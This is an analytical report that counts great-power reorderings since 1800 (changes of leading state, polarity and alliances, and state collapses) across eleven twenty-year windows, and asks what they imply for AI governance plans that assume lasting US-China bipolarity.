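# How Often the Great-Power Order Changes in Twenty Years, and What That Means for AI Plans Built on US-China Bipolarity

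## Great powers, polarity and twenty-year windows

The great-power order is the arrangement of the world's strongest states: which one is the most powerful, how many others can compete with it, and who sides with whom. Many people who write plans for governing advanced AI assume that the United States and China will remain the two leading powers, so that a treaty between them, or a lasting American lead, would settle most of what needs settling. Some of these plans extend ten or twenty years ahead, and the history of the last two centuries gives some idea of how often the order has stayed in place that long.

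George Friedman, an American geopolitical forecaster who founded the private intelligence firm Stratfor, opened his 2009 book *The Next 100 Years* by asking the reader to imagine six summers, twenty years apart (the blog Sunlit Uplands reprinted the passage). In 1900 Europe is at peace and rules most of the Eastern Hemisphere, and serious people think trade has made a European war impossible, or at least very short. By 1920 war has torn the continent apart, four empires are gone, and the peace treaty seems certain to keep Germany down. By 1940 Germany has conquered France and is allied with the Soviet Union. By 1960 Germany has been defeated, the Americans and the Soviets have split Europe, and everyone is preparing for a war between the two. By 1980 the United States has lost in Vietnam, seems to be in retreat, and relies on Maoist China to help contain the Soviets. By 2000 the Soviet Union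 is gone, and people believe economics has pushed geopolitics aside.

Friedman concluded that the way the world looks now "is not at all how it will look in twenty years", or even sooner. But he also wrote, "There is no magic twenty-year cycle," and attributed the pattern to people's habit of taking whatever dominates at the moment to be permanent. He thought a disciplined observer in 1900 could have got the general outlines right, since Germany's insecure position between France and Russia was plain to see, and both Tocqueville and Nietzsche had foreseen the rise of America and Russia. In *The Next 100 Years*, a talk at the Carnegie Council, Friedman (2009) complained that the CIA had forecast the rise of India and China by drawing straight lines. He was "not impressed by China" himself, a judgment that now looks wrong.

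Linton Wells II, a Pentagon official, had already done much the same thing decade by decade. Conversable Economist's *Difficulties of making predictions* (2018) reproduces his memo of April 12, 2001, written five months before the September 11 attacks. It begins in 1900 with a security official in Britain, then the world's greatest power, who is wary of France. By 1910 France is an ally and Germany is the enemy. By 1920 Britain has won its war with Germany and is in a naval arms race with the United States and Japan, which had just fought on its side. By 1950 Britain is no longer the greatest power. Wells continued through Vietnam, the Iranian revolution and the end of the Soviet Union, and predicted that 2010 would be "very little like we expect". Donald Rumsfeld, then secretary of defense, recalled in *Planning for Uncertainty* that he forwarded the memo to President George W. Bush because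 it captured his own view of forecasting.

These exercises are good at shaking a reader's confidence, but they don't measure anything. For one thing, the person who runs the exercise picks the dates. Friedman and Wells both start in 1900, which leaves out the whole nineteenth century. At the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, Andrew Hoehn and two colleagues repeated the exercise in *Can Washington Successfully Prepare for the Future?* (2018) over 1910–1935, 1950–1975 and 1990–2015. Each of those periods opens within a few years of a large shock. (In fairness, the gaps between them leave out the Second World War, which would have helped the RAND team's case.)

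The exercises also lump together surprising events and changes in the great-power order. Wells was right that 2010 would surprise people, who had by then lived through September 11, the Iraq war and a financial crisis. But the United States was the strongest state in both 2001 and 2010. Similarly, the RAND team credits President Truman with predicting in January 1950 that the United States would stay at the center of world affairs. It did, though he did not foresee the two wars in Asia that it would soon be fighting. An order can last for decades despite surprising events, so counting changes in the order requires definitions that distinguish the two.

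### Great powers, leading states and polarity

A great power is a state strong enough to compete militarily and politically with the strongest state in the world. The Soviet Union is the standard example. Its economy was at most about 44 percent the size of the American one, according to Jennifer Lind's *Back to Bipolarity* (2024), yet it absorbed American diplomatic and military energy for decades.

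Scholars agree on the general idea of a great power but disagree about where to draw the line, and Lind collects several of their definitions. For John Mearsheimer, a great power must be able to put up a serious fight in an all-out conventional war against the strongest state. For Paul Kennedy, it must be able to hold its own against any other nation. Nuno Monteiro sets a higher bar, requiring that a state be able to fight a sustained campaign, without help, in an important region outside its own, on a scale close to what the strongest state can manage. A country with a formidable army but no means of sending it overseas could therefore meet Mearsheimer's definition but not Monteiro's.

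For the period before 1950 these differences matter less than one might expect, because historians largely agree on the names. This is the list that Lind takes from earlier scholars:

| State | Counted as a great power | Counted as the leading state |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1820–1990 | 1820–1890 |
| Russia, later the Soviet Union | 1820–1990 | never |
| France | 1820–1990 | never |
| Prussia, later Germany | 1820–1990 | never |
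| Austria | 1820–1918 | never |
| Italy | 1860–1940 | never |
| United States | 1900–1990 | 1900–1990 |
| Japan | 1900–1940 | never |
| China | 1950–1990 | never |

Scholars no longer agree on which states count as great powers after 1950. Kenneth Waltz, a leading theorist of international politics, counted only two, leaving out the European states. Some scholars include Cold War China, and others do not.

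The leading state is the most powerful state in the system at a given time, such as Britain in 1860 or the United States in 1950. It can be hard to identify. Around 1820 Russia had a claim on military grounds, but Lind chose Britain because of its economy. The table puts the United States in the lead from 1900, whereas Wells's official in "the world's greatest power" in that year is British. Economic size supports the 1900 date, while naval reach and empire support a later one. The lead did pass from Britain to the United States, but the sources are consistent with almost any date in the first half of the twentieth century.

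Polarity is the number of great powers that stand clearly above the rest. A system with one is unipolar, with two bipolar, and with three or more multipolar. The Cold War was bipolar even though the table lists six great powers for those years, because the two superpowers were so far ahead of everyone else. Europe before 1914 was multipolar, and the 1990s, after the Soviet collapse, were unipolar.

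Scholars disagree about whether the world is now unipolar, bipolar or multipolar. Lind (2025), in *The Multipolar Mirage*, argues that only the United States and China now qualify as great powers, and that Russia, India, Germany and Japan fall short. Others call the world multipolar because of the growing weight of middle powers, which have real influence, often regional, but not great-power status. A third group thinks the world is still unipolar, dominated by the United States. Toft (2025), in *From Unipolarity to Bipolarity*, treats the shift from American primacy to US-China bipolarity as a transformation of the whole system. If Lind and Toft are right, AI planners are starting from a two-power order that is itself new. The Chinese scholar Yan Xuetong dates it to 2019.

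### Three kinds of reordering

"Reordering" means any hegemonic shift, alliance reversal or state collapse that involves at least one great power.

A hegemonic shift is a change of leading state or a change of polarity. These need separate counts because either can happen without the other. When the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, the system went from two poles to one, but the United States remained the leading state.

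In an alliance reversal, allies become adversaries or adversaries become allies, with a great power on at least one side. Wells's memo uses Britain and France as its example. The *Memorandum on the present state of British Relations with France and Germany* (1907), an internal British government paper, describes their agreement of April 1904 as an effort to settle differences that had caused "perpetual friction" between them. The agreement resolved colonial disputes but did not oblige either country to fight for the other. Wells called them allies by 1910, but they were not allies if the term requires a formal treaty of alliance.

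The phrase "on at least one side" also makes the count far higher than one limited to pairs of great powers. Iran's change from key American ally to adversary in 1979, for example, meets the definition because the United States is a great power.

State collapse means the breakup of a state or the loss of its central authority, as in the Soviet Union in 1991. State death is the loss of independent existence through conquest, merger or dissolution, and it can happen without collapse, as when the Soviet Union annexed Estonia in 1940. Regime collapse is the fall of a system of government while the state survives, as when France lost its emperor in 1870 and became a republic. Friedman's line about the four empires that were gone by 1920 does not distinguish among the three. Austria-Hungary broke up into separate countries. Germany lost its monarchy and some of its land but remained a single state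 with a working government. Russia is harder to classify because it lost its monarchy and then, during the civil war, much of its central authority.

Many important events are not reorderings of any of the three kinds. An election, a coup or a change of leader does not count, however much policy changes afterwards, and neither does a small transfer of territory. The Great Depression and the Vietnam War do not count in themselves, though both appear in these lists of surprises. A war counts only through its effect on the ranking, alliances or survival of a great power.

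### Base rates, reference classes and priors

The rest of this section relies mostly on three terms from forecasting. Suppose a family hires a builder to fit a new kitchen in six weeks and learns that twelve of the builder's last twenty kitchens ran late. The *base rate* is how often a kind of event has happened in a defined set of past cases, here 60 percent. The *reference class* is the set of cases chosen as comparable, here the twenty kitchens. A different set, such as every job the builder ever did or every kitchen fitted in town that year, would probably have given a different number. The family also uses 60 percent as their *prior*, the probability they assign before they look at anything specific to their own kitchen. When they find out that the cabinets, which caused most of the earlier delays, have already been delivered, they lower their estimate.

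*Long range subjective probability*, a study of expert forecasts made in 1988 and 1997, covers national borders and nuclear-power status because these have "low base rates of change". Those low rates are compatible with frequent upheaval across the great-power system. Any given country's borders are unlikely to change in a given period, but a system with six or eight great powers, and several dozen relationships that could sour, has many more chances for something to go wrong somewhere. A rate per country and a rate for the whole system measure different things, and it's easy to quote one in support of a claim about the other.

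### The counting rule

The count divides the years 1800 to 2019 into eleven fixed twenty-year windows. For each kind of event, the basic figure is the number of windows with at least one case, because someone planning for a twenty-year period wants to know whether such an event is likely to happen at all. Two Soviet-sized collapses in the same window would therefore count once.

Each kind of event has two counts, a strict one that includes only clear cases and a broad one that adds doubtful ones. A single count would be misleading because it would hide how much the result depends on judgment calls, such as whether the Anglo-French agreement of 1904 was close enough to count as an alliance.

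The boundaries of fixed windows are arbitrary, and a drawn-out change such as Britain's loss of the lead has to be assigned to one window or another. Yan dates the start of bipolarity to 2019, the last year of the last window, and a scholar who preferred 2021 would remove it from the count. But fixed boundaries do protect against choosing dates to suit the conclusion, because the count includes quiet periods as well as 1914 and 1945.

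Eleven windows is also a small sample. Each one accounts for about nine percentage points, so a single disputed case can move a base rate from 36 to 45 percent. Adding the rates for different kinds of event would count some upheavals twice, because the kinds overlap. The end of the Soviet Union, for example, was both a state collapse and a change of polarity. Finding how often *any* reordering occurred requires counting the windows that contain at least one.

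The window that began in 2020 runs to 2039 and is not yet seven years old, so this report counts it separately from the eleven others. Scoring it as a full window would understate the rate of change if no change had happened yet. Some commentators think one already has. *When the world's at stake*, an article in War on the Rocks, treats the crises in Ukraine, Iran and Venezuela as signs that a new international order is taking shape. It will be clearer by the end of the window whether one is.

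### The argument in five steps

The case for building upheaval into AI plans can be put as four premises and a conclusion:

1. Reorderings are common in twenty-year windows.
2. The next twenty years belong in the same reference class as those windows.
3. AI plans depend on the present order lasting.
4. Nothing known about today outweighs the historical record.
5. So AI plans should allow a substantial chance that the order changes.

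On a broad enough definition, almost every twenty-year window will contain a great-power reordering, but many of these would leave an agreement between Washington and Beijing untouched. If Turkey left NATO and sided with Russia, for example, that would be an alliance reversal with a great power on one side, but the United States and China would still be the two strongest states. The base rate that matters for a plan is therefore the rate of events that would break it.

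Treating the next twenty years as comparable to the past assumes stationarity, meaning that the underlying rate of an event does not change over time. Nuclear weapons are the main reason to doubt this, since most of the great upheavals before 1945 came through wars that nuclear-armed states have strong reasons not to fight. But the Soviet Union collapsed despite having thousands of warheads.

Some AI plans depend on the present order more than others. A treaty signed by only two governments is very vulnerable if one of them breaks up, more so than a technical standard that twenty countries have adopted.

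People who expect the two-power order to last usually dispute the fourth premise, and they have a good case. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who ran Friedman's exercise himself for The Washington Times (2012), starting from 1900 and from 1930, also defended the instinct it is meant to challenge. He said that what is happening now is happening "for a reason" and is therefore most likely to continue. Lind gives some of the reasons. By her figures, China is already further above the great-power threshold than the Soviet Union ever was, and skeptics have wrongly predicted its collapse or stagnation several times. She warns that assuming a competitor will collapse is a poor basis for policy. In the 2024 article, she expects China to remain a great power for the foreseeable future, "barring domestic political upheaval". That is a large exception, because the last bipolar order ended through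 upheaval inside a great power.

Friedman wrote that the world will not look the same in twenty years, but a planner can justify preparing a fallback with much less certainty. For an agreement meant to control a dangerous technology, even a one-in-five chance of change would be enough.

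## Changes in the leading state and in the number of great powers since 1800

Whether the great-power order changed in a given twenty-year period depends partly on how one measures power. On one widely used index, the Soviet Union passed the United States as the world's strongest state in the 1970s. On most other measures it never came close, and few historians think it did.

### CINC, GDP and the composite measure

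That index is the Composite Index of National Capability, or CINC, from the Correlates of War project, an academic effort that began compiling data on wars and states in the 1960s. The project's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)* covers 1816 to 2022 and has six indicators for each state: military spending, military personnel, energy consumption, iron and steel production, urban population and total population. A state's score for a year is the average of its shares of the world total on the six indicators. A state with 20 percent of the world's soldiers, 20 percent of its steel and 5 percent of everything else would score 10 percent. The highest score on record belongs to the United States in 1945, according to peacesciencer's *cow_nmc*, the documentation for a software package that conflict researchers use.

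CINC measures size well, and size was much of what mattered in the age of coal and steel. But it misses how advanced a country is, because it counts a ton of steel the same whoever makes it and whatever it is used for. The Soviet Union therefore ranks first on CINC in the 1970s, just when, as Lind points out, its failure to keep up with new technology was speeding its decline. China comes close to the United States in the 1980s, when China was still very poor, and India ranks third in 2007, far ahead of France, Germany and Britain.

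A count of leading-state changes based on CINC would have to include the Soviet Union taking the lead in the 1960–1979 window, and another change by 1991 at the latest, when the Soviet Union ceased to exist. The scores are also sensitive to data errors. When Correlates of War corrected a mistyped figure for the number of Russian soldiers in 2000, Russia's score for that year fell from 0.11 to 0.05.

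The simplest alternative is gross domestic product, the total value of what a country produces in a year. The economist Angus Maddison estimated it for centuries before governments collected the statistics, so it can be used to rank states in 1820 as well as today. But GDP can overstate the power of a very populous country, whose people may consume nearly everything they produce and leave little for ships or guns. On Maddison's estimates, China had by far the largest economy in the world in 1820, but it was not the leading state, and Britain defeated it easily two decades later. Adjusted for lower Chinese prices, China's GDP is also the largest now, at 130 percent of American GDP in 2023. At market exchange rates, the American economy is still larger.

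Michael Beckley, a political scientist who expects American primacy to last, is among those who recommend multiplying GDP by GDP per person, which Lind calls the composite measure. This is the same as squaring GDP and dividing by population, so if two countries each produce $10 trillion a year, one with 100 million people and the other with a billion, the less populous one scores ten times as high. China's GDP is 130 percent of the American level, but its composite score is 36 percent of the American score.

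### How strong a great power has to be

Most arguments about who is a great power fail because they lack a threshold. People say that China is "catching up" or "far behind" without saying how close it needs to be. Lind's 2024 article tries to derive a threshold from history. She takes the agreed list of great powers for 1820 to 1990 and looks for measures that reproduce it, without defining power.

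For each great power in each decade, Lind divided its GDP by that of the leading state (Britain, then the United States). She calls each pairing, such as France and the United States in 1950, a dyad-decade. The economic data yielded 76 dyad-decades, covering 1820 and 1860 to 1990 (the figures for 1830 to 1850 were too sparse), and the military data yielded 92. She took the middle half of the ratios as the normal range for a great power.

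| Measure, as a percentage of the leading state's | Normal range for great powers, 1820–1990 | Median | China, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 17–45 | 27 | 130 |
| GDP × GDP per person | 8–28 | 15 | 36 |
| Military spending | 23–105 | 48 | 32 |
| Military personnel | 88–267 | 175 | 153 |

The typical great power, then, competed with the leading state while producing about a quarter as much. The personnel figures are so high because Britain and the United States kept small armies compared with their rivals.

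A good measure should also exclude countries that were not great powers, so Lind compared great powers with all other countries across 969 observations. GDP and the composite separated the two groups well. GDP per person, which analysts often cite to show that China is weak, did not, because many rich countries were never great powers and some great powers were fairly poor. Before the Second World War, Japan fielded advanced ships and aircraft with an income per person at or below the bottom of the normal range. Soviet income per person peaked at 37 percent of the American level, but the country still built world-class rockets and nuclear weapons by keeping its people short of consumer goods.

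Military spending identifies countries that could be great powers but choose not to be. By 1980 Japan's composite score was 32 percent of the American score, twice the median for a great power, but its military spending was only 6 percent of the American level.

China passes on all four measures. Lind also compares it with the Soviet Union at its 1970 peak and finds it ahead on everything except military spending. China devotes an estimated 1.7 to 2 percent of its GDP to defense, against 12 to 14 percent for the Soviets, so it has plenty of room to spend more. (The article is careless about the Soviet economy, whose peak it puts at 44 percent of American GDP in one place and 37 percent in another. Since 37 is also its figure for income per person, the second number may be a slip.)

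No other country apart from the United States passes on all four measures. Japan and Germany have large enough economies, but their military spending is 5 and 7 percent of the American level. India has enough GDP and enough soldiers, but scores only 6 percent on the composite and 8 to 10 percent on military spending. Russia is at the low end of the range on the composite and below it on both military measures.

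The case for excluding Russia from the great powers is weak because the test is so strict. The normal range is the middle half of past cases, so a quarter of the ratios for recognized great powers fell below it, and today's candidates have to reach it on all four measures. That rule would have excluded many states that historians call great powers. Its strictness matters less to the claim that the world is bipolar, which depends on how far the United States and China are ahead of the third-ranked country, and by Lind's figures that gap is very wide.

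The gap with the United States can also close or open quickly. China's composite score was 2 percent of the American one in 1990 and passed the 8 percent threshold in 2002. Japan's rose from 6 to 21 percent between 1960 and 1970. Lind thinks the most likely route to a multipolar world is the continued rise of India, which today is about where Japan was in 1960.

### One pole, two or several

Beckley used the same composite measure and concluded that China lags far behind the United States. Lind, using newer data, put China at 36 percent of the US level and concluded that it is a superpower. They disagree mainly about the benchmark for a second pole. China falls far short if a second pole must nearly match the leader, but if it only has to be able to wage a serious and prolonged contest, 36 percent is more than double what the typical great power had.

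Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth, who called multipolarity a myth in a 2023 Foreign Affairs article, put more weight on technology and on the ability to operate worldwide. The United States controls the open seas, the skies above them and much of space in a way that China can't, and it has a large network of allies.

The Soviet Union didn't have those things either. Lind notes that the Soviet Union could not have contested an air battle over the Mediterranean or a surface battle in the Atlantic, yet the Cold War is generally called bipolar. If China's lack of global reach makes the world unipolar today, then the world was probably unipolar in 1970 as well. The best reply is that the Soviets spent far more on their military relative to the United States than China does now, and had a huge army in the middle of Europe. That is a real difference, though it would disappear if China decided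 to spend more.

Those who see a multipolar world mostly point to the influence of middle powers. Emma Ashford and Evan Cooper argued in Foreign Policy in 2023 that capable middle powers will help shape events in the coming decades, and Paul Poast made a similar case that year in World Politics Review. Lind agrees with Ashford and Cooper about the middle powers, but argues that India's or Turkey's freedom to act independently doesn't make it a pole. The distinction has some value for planners, because a middle power could cause a treaty between the two strongest states to fail even in a bipolar world.

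Whether the 2000–2019 window counts as a change depends on which of these readings is right. If the world is still unipolar, it contains no change. If China became a second pole, polarity changed within the window, whether the change is dated to 2002, when China passed Lind's composite threshold, or to 2019, Yan Xuetong's date. If several other states have become poles too, polarity also changed, but to an order that a two-party AI treaty would suit less well.

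### Who joined the great powers and who left

Another way to count changes is to track which states are classed as great powers. Correlates of War's *State System Membership (v2024)* (2025) gives the dates when each state became and stopped being a major power, the project's term for a great power. J. David Singer and Melvin Small drew up the original list, which rests largely on agreement among scholars. *Conceptual and Operational Rules for Major Powers*, a book appendix that compares the main lists, explains why firmer rules are hard to find. One popular test is whether a state can fight a major war, but a major war is usually defined as one that major powers fight. Another is whether a state has interests outside its own region, which would exclude Austria-Hungary and Japan.

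The table uses the Correlates of War dates. That list begins in 1816, so the date of Spain's departure comes from Jack Levy's longer list, which the political scientist Joshua Goldstein reprints.

| Window | Joined or rejoined | Left |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1819 | none | Spain (1808) |
| 1820–1839 | none | none |
| 1840–1859 | none | none |
| 1860–1879 | Italy (1860) | none |
| 1880–1899 | Japan (1895), United States (1899) | none |
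| 1900–1919 | none | Russia (1917), Germany (1918), Austria-Hungary (1918) |
| 1920–1939 | Soviet Union (1922), Germany (1925) | none |
| 1940–1959 | France (1945), China (1950) | France (1940), Italy (1943), Germany (1945), Japan (1945) |
| 1960–1979 | none | none |
| 1980–1999 | Germany (1991), Japan (1991) | none |
| 2000–2019 | none | none |

Seven of the eleven windows contain at least one change of membership. The other lists differ mostly in details, except for Waltz's, which has only two powers during the Cold War. Levy has Japan joining in 1905 and China in 1949. The return of Germany and Japan in 1991 is the oddest entry, because neither has come near Lind's military thresholds since 1945. Without it, six windows would contain a change.

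The set of great powers has changed more often than the leading state, but most of these changes were not hegemonic shifts. Italy's entry in 1860 raised the number of great powers from five to six, but the system was multipolar before and after. France lost its great-power status in 1940 and regained it five years later. The count therefore includes a membership change only if the system's polarity also changed.

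### Other counts of rise and decline

In *Graceful Decline?*, Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent (2011) looked for every time since 1870 that a great power fell at least one place in the great powers' GDP ranking and stayed down for five years or more. They found eighteen cases, or roughly one every eight years. In a policy brief on the same research, International Security's *Resurrecting Retrenchment*, they report that the declining power cut back its commitments in eleven to fifteen of the eighteen cases. Six of the fifteen that cut back later recovered their old rank. War broke out close to the change of rank in only one to four cases, or 6 to 22 percent.

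By this count, great powers often rise and fall, but the method treats a drop from fourth place to fifth the same as a drop from first to second, and most of the cases don't involve first place. MacDonald and Parent's 2018 book *Twilight of the Titans* studies six cases in detail: Britain in 1872 and 1908, Russia in 1888 and 1908, and France in 1893 and 1925. Only the British case of 1872 involves first place, and it dates from about the time American output overtook British output on Maddison's estimates.

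In *Decline or Renewal?*, the historian Philip Zelikow (2019) agreed with their argument but disliked their data. Their book has sixteen cases, down from eighteen, and none is from the United States or China, so the method missed the famine of the Great Leap Forward, the chaos of the Cultural Revolution, and the American troubles of the 1970s. Zelikow would rather look for moments when a country's leaders seriously debated its decline, which he imagines might triple the number of cases.

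He also shows that changes among states below the top can matter greatly. Russia lost a war with Japan and went through a revolution in 1904–1905, then recovered so fast that by July 1914 the German chancellor was describing Russia's growing military power to his aide as a threat. Russia never became the leading state, but its recovery helped turn a Balkan crisis into the First World War.

At the other extreme are theories in which the leading state changes about once a century. George Modelski and William R. Thompson, the best-known theorists of "long cycles", ranked states mainly by their share of the world's major warships. In their scheme Portugal led in the sixteenth century, the Netherlands in the seventeenth, Britain in the eighteenth and nineteenth, and the United States after 1945. *The Rise and Decline of U.S. Hegemony In Evolutionary Perspective* (Chase-Dunn and Zhai, 2025) comes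 from a different tradition, which stresses capitalism and trade, but describes a similar sequence of Dutch, British and American periods with spells of rivalry in between. In both accounts the leading state changed only once after 1815.

Graham Allison's *Destined for War* (2017), probably the most famous count, lists sixteen cases over five centuries in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and finds that twelve ended in war. Ten of the sixteen fall wholly or partly after 1800, which could give the impression that the lead is contested about every twenty years.

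But Allison counted rivalries, and in most of them the challenger lost. Germany twice failed to displace Britain, and Japan and the Soviet Union failed against the United States. Of the cases since 1800, only the American rise past Britain ended with a new leading state. Some of the others were not contests for world leadership, such as Japan's wars with China and Russia around 1900 and the growing influence of a reunified Germany within Europe.

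Critics usually object that Allison chose his cases by judgment, and that famous rivalries tend to be famous because they ended in war. MacDonald and Parent instead picked cases by a fixed rule about GDP rankings, regardless of what happened next, and found war in at most 22 percent of them, compared with 75 percent for Allison. The two studies define their cases differently, so selection may not explain the whole gap, but it probably explains much of it. Zelikow thinks talk of war as the probable outcome is exaggerated and even dangerous.

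### Testing the candidates

That leaves five serious candidates for a hegemonic shift since 1800. The Soviet lead of the 1970s is not one of them because it appears only in CINC.

| Candidate | Possible dates | Change of leading state | Change of polarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| France's defeat | 1814–1815 | Doubtful: France to Britain | No |
| American rise past Britain | 1872–1945 | Yes | No |
| Outcome of the Second World War | 1945 | No, apart from the American rise | Yes: multipolar to bipolar |
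| End of the Soviet Union | 1991 | No | Yes: bipolar to unipolar |
| China's rise | 2002–2019 | No | Doubtful: unipolar to bipolar |

**France, 1815.** Napoleon controlled most of the continent in 1810, but a coalition that included Austria, Prussia, Russia and Britain pushed him out of Germany and forced him to abdicate in 1814. If France was the leading state before then, the lead changed. But Britain already had the stronger navy and was the first country to industrialize. Modelski and Thompson have it leading both before and after the war, and Allison treats it as the ruling power that France was challenging. Neither CINC nor Lind's data goes back that far. The case belongs only in the broad count. Polarity didn't change, since there were several great powers throughout.

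The United States replaced Britain as the leading state, and only the date is in doubt. The change came around 1872 by GDP and in 1900 on Lind's list. *Conceptual and Operational Rules for Major Powers* describes two lists of "global contenders", a small group of states far stronger than the other major powers. One list adds the United States in 1900 and the other in 1945. The appendix favors 1945, on the grounds that the United States did not play an active part as a global contender until then.

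Both sides have a point, because between the world wars the United States had the largest industrial economy but a small army, and it stayed out of the League of Nations. By 1945 Britain was no longer ahead on any measure. The strict count therefore puts the change in 1940–1959, and the broad count in 1900–1919.

The clear cases are 1945 and 1991. The Second World War removed Germany, Japan and Italy from the top rank and left Britain and France far behind the two superpowers. The end of the Soviet Union then left the United States as the only superpower. Some people would date these changes slightly differently, and Chase-Dunn and Zhai put the Soviet demise in 1989, but none of these dates moves either change out of its window.

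Lind gives strong evidence that China can compete with the United States about as well as the Soviet Union did, so the world looks bipolar now by the standard that makes the Cold War bipolar. That is still a judgment, and Beckley, Brooks and Wohlforth reject it. China leads on price-adjusted GDP, but that is too narrow a basis for saying that the leading state has changed, since China trails on the composite and on military spending. The 2000–2019 window therefore goes into the broad count of polarity changes but into neither count of changes in the leading state.

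This gives the following totals:

| Type of change | Strict count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|
| Leading state | 1 of 11 windows | 2 of 11 |
| Polarity | 2 of 11 | 3 of 11 |
| Either one | 2 of 11 (18 percent) | 5 of 11 (45 percent) |

In the strict count, the two types of change overlap because the American lead and the bipolar system both date from 1940–1959. Using Lind's date of 1900 for the American lead would raise the strict total to three, while using 1945 would lower the broad total to four.

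Four of the five windows in the broad count are among the six after 1900. Neither count includes a hegemonic shift in the four windows from 1820 to 1899, unless we define the leading state by GDP alone, which puts the United States in the lead in 1872.

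## Great-power alliance reversals since 1800

Britain remained the leading state through all four twenty-year windows from 1820 to 1899, but the great powers kept changing allies. Austria and Prussia invaded Denmark together in 1864, went to war with each other in 1866, and signed a defensive alliance in 1879.

Changes like these are hard to count, because alliances end or fail in several ways and most of them don't turn friends into enemies.

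### Expired, canceled, dishonored, reversed

An alliance can simply expire. The Soviet Union and China signed a thirty-year treaty in 1950, and China let it lapse in 1980. A government can also cancel an alliance early, as the United States did in January 1980, when it ended its defense treaty with Taiwan to meet one of Beijing's conditions for diplomatic relations. An ally can break its promise by staying out when its partner needs help, as France did in 1938 when Germany threatened Czechoslovakia. In a reversal, a state goes further and turns against its ally, as Italy did in 1915 when it attacked Austria-Hungary, its ally since 1882.

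The end of an alliance is easily confused with a turn to hostility between the allies. The United States kept selling weapons to Taiwan after canceling their defense treaty, and France and Czechoslovakia never became enemies, even after France abandoned its ally at Munich in 1938. The treaty between Moscow and Beijing was still in force in March 1969, when Soviet and Chinese troops were killing each other over an island in the Ussuri River. Going by the treaty's dates alone, that alliance would appear to have lasted its full thirty years.

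### How often allies keep their promises

Political scientists have mostly studied whether allies honor their promises in war, and their estimates of how often this happens range from about a quarter to three quarters of the time. *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm 2023), a review for the Norwegian Defense Research Establishment, traces the low estimates to two studies from the 1980s that found rates of 27 and 23 percent. Both mainly measured whether a state joined its ally's war.

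That is a poor test, since many treaties promise only neutrality or consultation, or apply only to certain enemies. For instance, the United States had limited its commitment under the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization to communist aggression, so India's war with Pakistan in 1971 did not trigger it. (A separate 1959 agreement with Pakistan did apply, which shows how hard these cases are to classify.) *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (Leeds, Long and Mitchell 2000) compared what each ally did with what it had promised and found a higher rate, 74.5 percent, for the period up to 1945.

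Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, found that states kept their alliance commitments about 75 percent of the time between 1816 and 1944. States were more likely to break a commitment if their power or their way of making policy had changed since they signed it. Nondemocracies and major powers also broke commitments more often, and Leeds thinks this is because both suffer less for doing so.

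Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann (2018) then extended the same approach to 2003, and the share of alliance promises kept fell to 50 percent. For defense pacts alone, it was 41 percent. Almost all of the fall comes from the years after 1945. Storm counts 59 occasions before then and 43 afterwards, and the published percentages fit about 36 kept promises in the first period and 6 in the second. In these data, the United States has kept none of its alliance promises since 1945.

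That would surprise the Western Europeans and the Japanese, who have relied on American protection for more than seventy years. Storm attributes the result to a method that suits modern American alliances badly. It covers only wars between states, which excludes the September 11 attacks, the one occasion on which NATO has invoked its mutual defense clause. Help counts only if the ally contributes at least 1,000 troops or suffers at least 100 battle deaths. In the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958, American warships escorted Taiwan's supply convoys and no wider war followed, but the method still counts this as an American failure. It also counts the 1969 war between Honduras and El Salvador as one, although the United States had treaty commitments to both sides.

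The bigger problem is selection bias. An alliance that deters attackers never enters the data, however reliable it is. By Storm's figures, war tested 53 percent of the defense alliances in force before 1945 but only 19 percent of those in force between 1945 and 2003, and those tested were probably the weaker ones.

Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025), in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, re-examined the record using updated data and several coding rules. They estimate that allies fulfilled about two thirds of the alliances that wars invoked over two hundred years. They also find lower reliability after 1945, especially for alliances with many members, but trace this to a small number of closely related cases. Two thirds is probably the best single figure to use, though the postwar part of it rests on very little evidence.

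Researchers also disagree about the causes. Nieman and Gibler argue that democracies look like better allies only because they tend to be in peaceful regions, where nobody asks them to keep their promises. The democratic advantage disappears once they account for how dangerous each region is. On their view, alliances are most likely to fail in dangerous regions, where their members need them.

None of these studies measures reversals. Their headline rates combine allies that stay out of a war with allies that join the enemy, because the coding rules treat both as the same kind of violation. The studies leave out adversaries who become allies, since there was no promise to break. They also count only violations that occur in war, so they would miss a peacetime break like the one between the United States and the Soviet Union in the late 1940s.

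### How long alliances last and why states leave them

The best evidence on alliance cancellation comes from the Alliance Treaty Obligations and Provisions (ATOP) dataset, which records what each alliance treaty promised and how it ended. *Premature Alliance Termination* (Leeds and Savun, 2006) uses 304 bilateral alliances from ATOP, formed from 1816 to 1989.

| How the alliance ended | Number | Share | Average duration in years |
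|---|---|---|---|
| One side broke or canceled it | 105 | 34% | 8.8 |
| The members replaced it with different obligations | 75 | 25% | 14.3 |
| It ran to its end date | 47 | 16% | 7.9 |
| A member lost its independence | 33 | 11% | 11.2 |
| Still in force in 2001, or renewed on the same terms | 44 | 15% | not counted |

So 59 percent ended early because at least one government decided to change the arrangement. Leeds and Savun give the average duration as 9.3 years, although the averages for their four groups imply about 10.5. Both figures somewhat understate how long alliances last because they omit those still running in 2001. Even so, the usual alliance has lasted roughly half of a twenty-year window.

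American alliances have lasted far longer, more than 40 years on average according to Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favors a more restrained foreign policy. But Beckley (2015), in *The Myth of Entangling Alliances*, points out that the United States made only one alliance in its first 165 years, with France during the Revolutionary War, and has signed defense pacts with more than 60 countries since the Second World War. The 40-year average could therefore mean either that the United States is an unusually steady ally or that a single long arrangement has not ended yet, and the data don't show which.

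Leeds and Savun estimated what changes the hazard rate, here the chance that an alliance ends early in a given year if it has survived until then. The rate was 88 percent higher when either member's share of world power had moved by more than 10 percent since signing, which would raise a 5 percent chance of ending early that year to about 9 percent. It was 53 percent higher after a change in either member's political institutions and 62 percent higher after a drop in outside threats, though the threat result depends on how large a drop they required.

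Leeds and Savun found that a new alliance with an outsider raised the rate at which states dropped an existing alliance by 226 percent. They think this overstates the effect, because some states look for a new partner after deciding to drop the old one. They also measure power with CINC, an index that ranks the Soviet Union above the United States in the 1970s.

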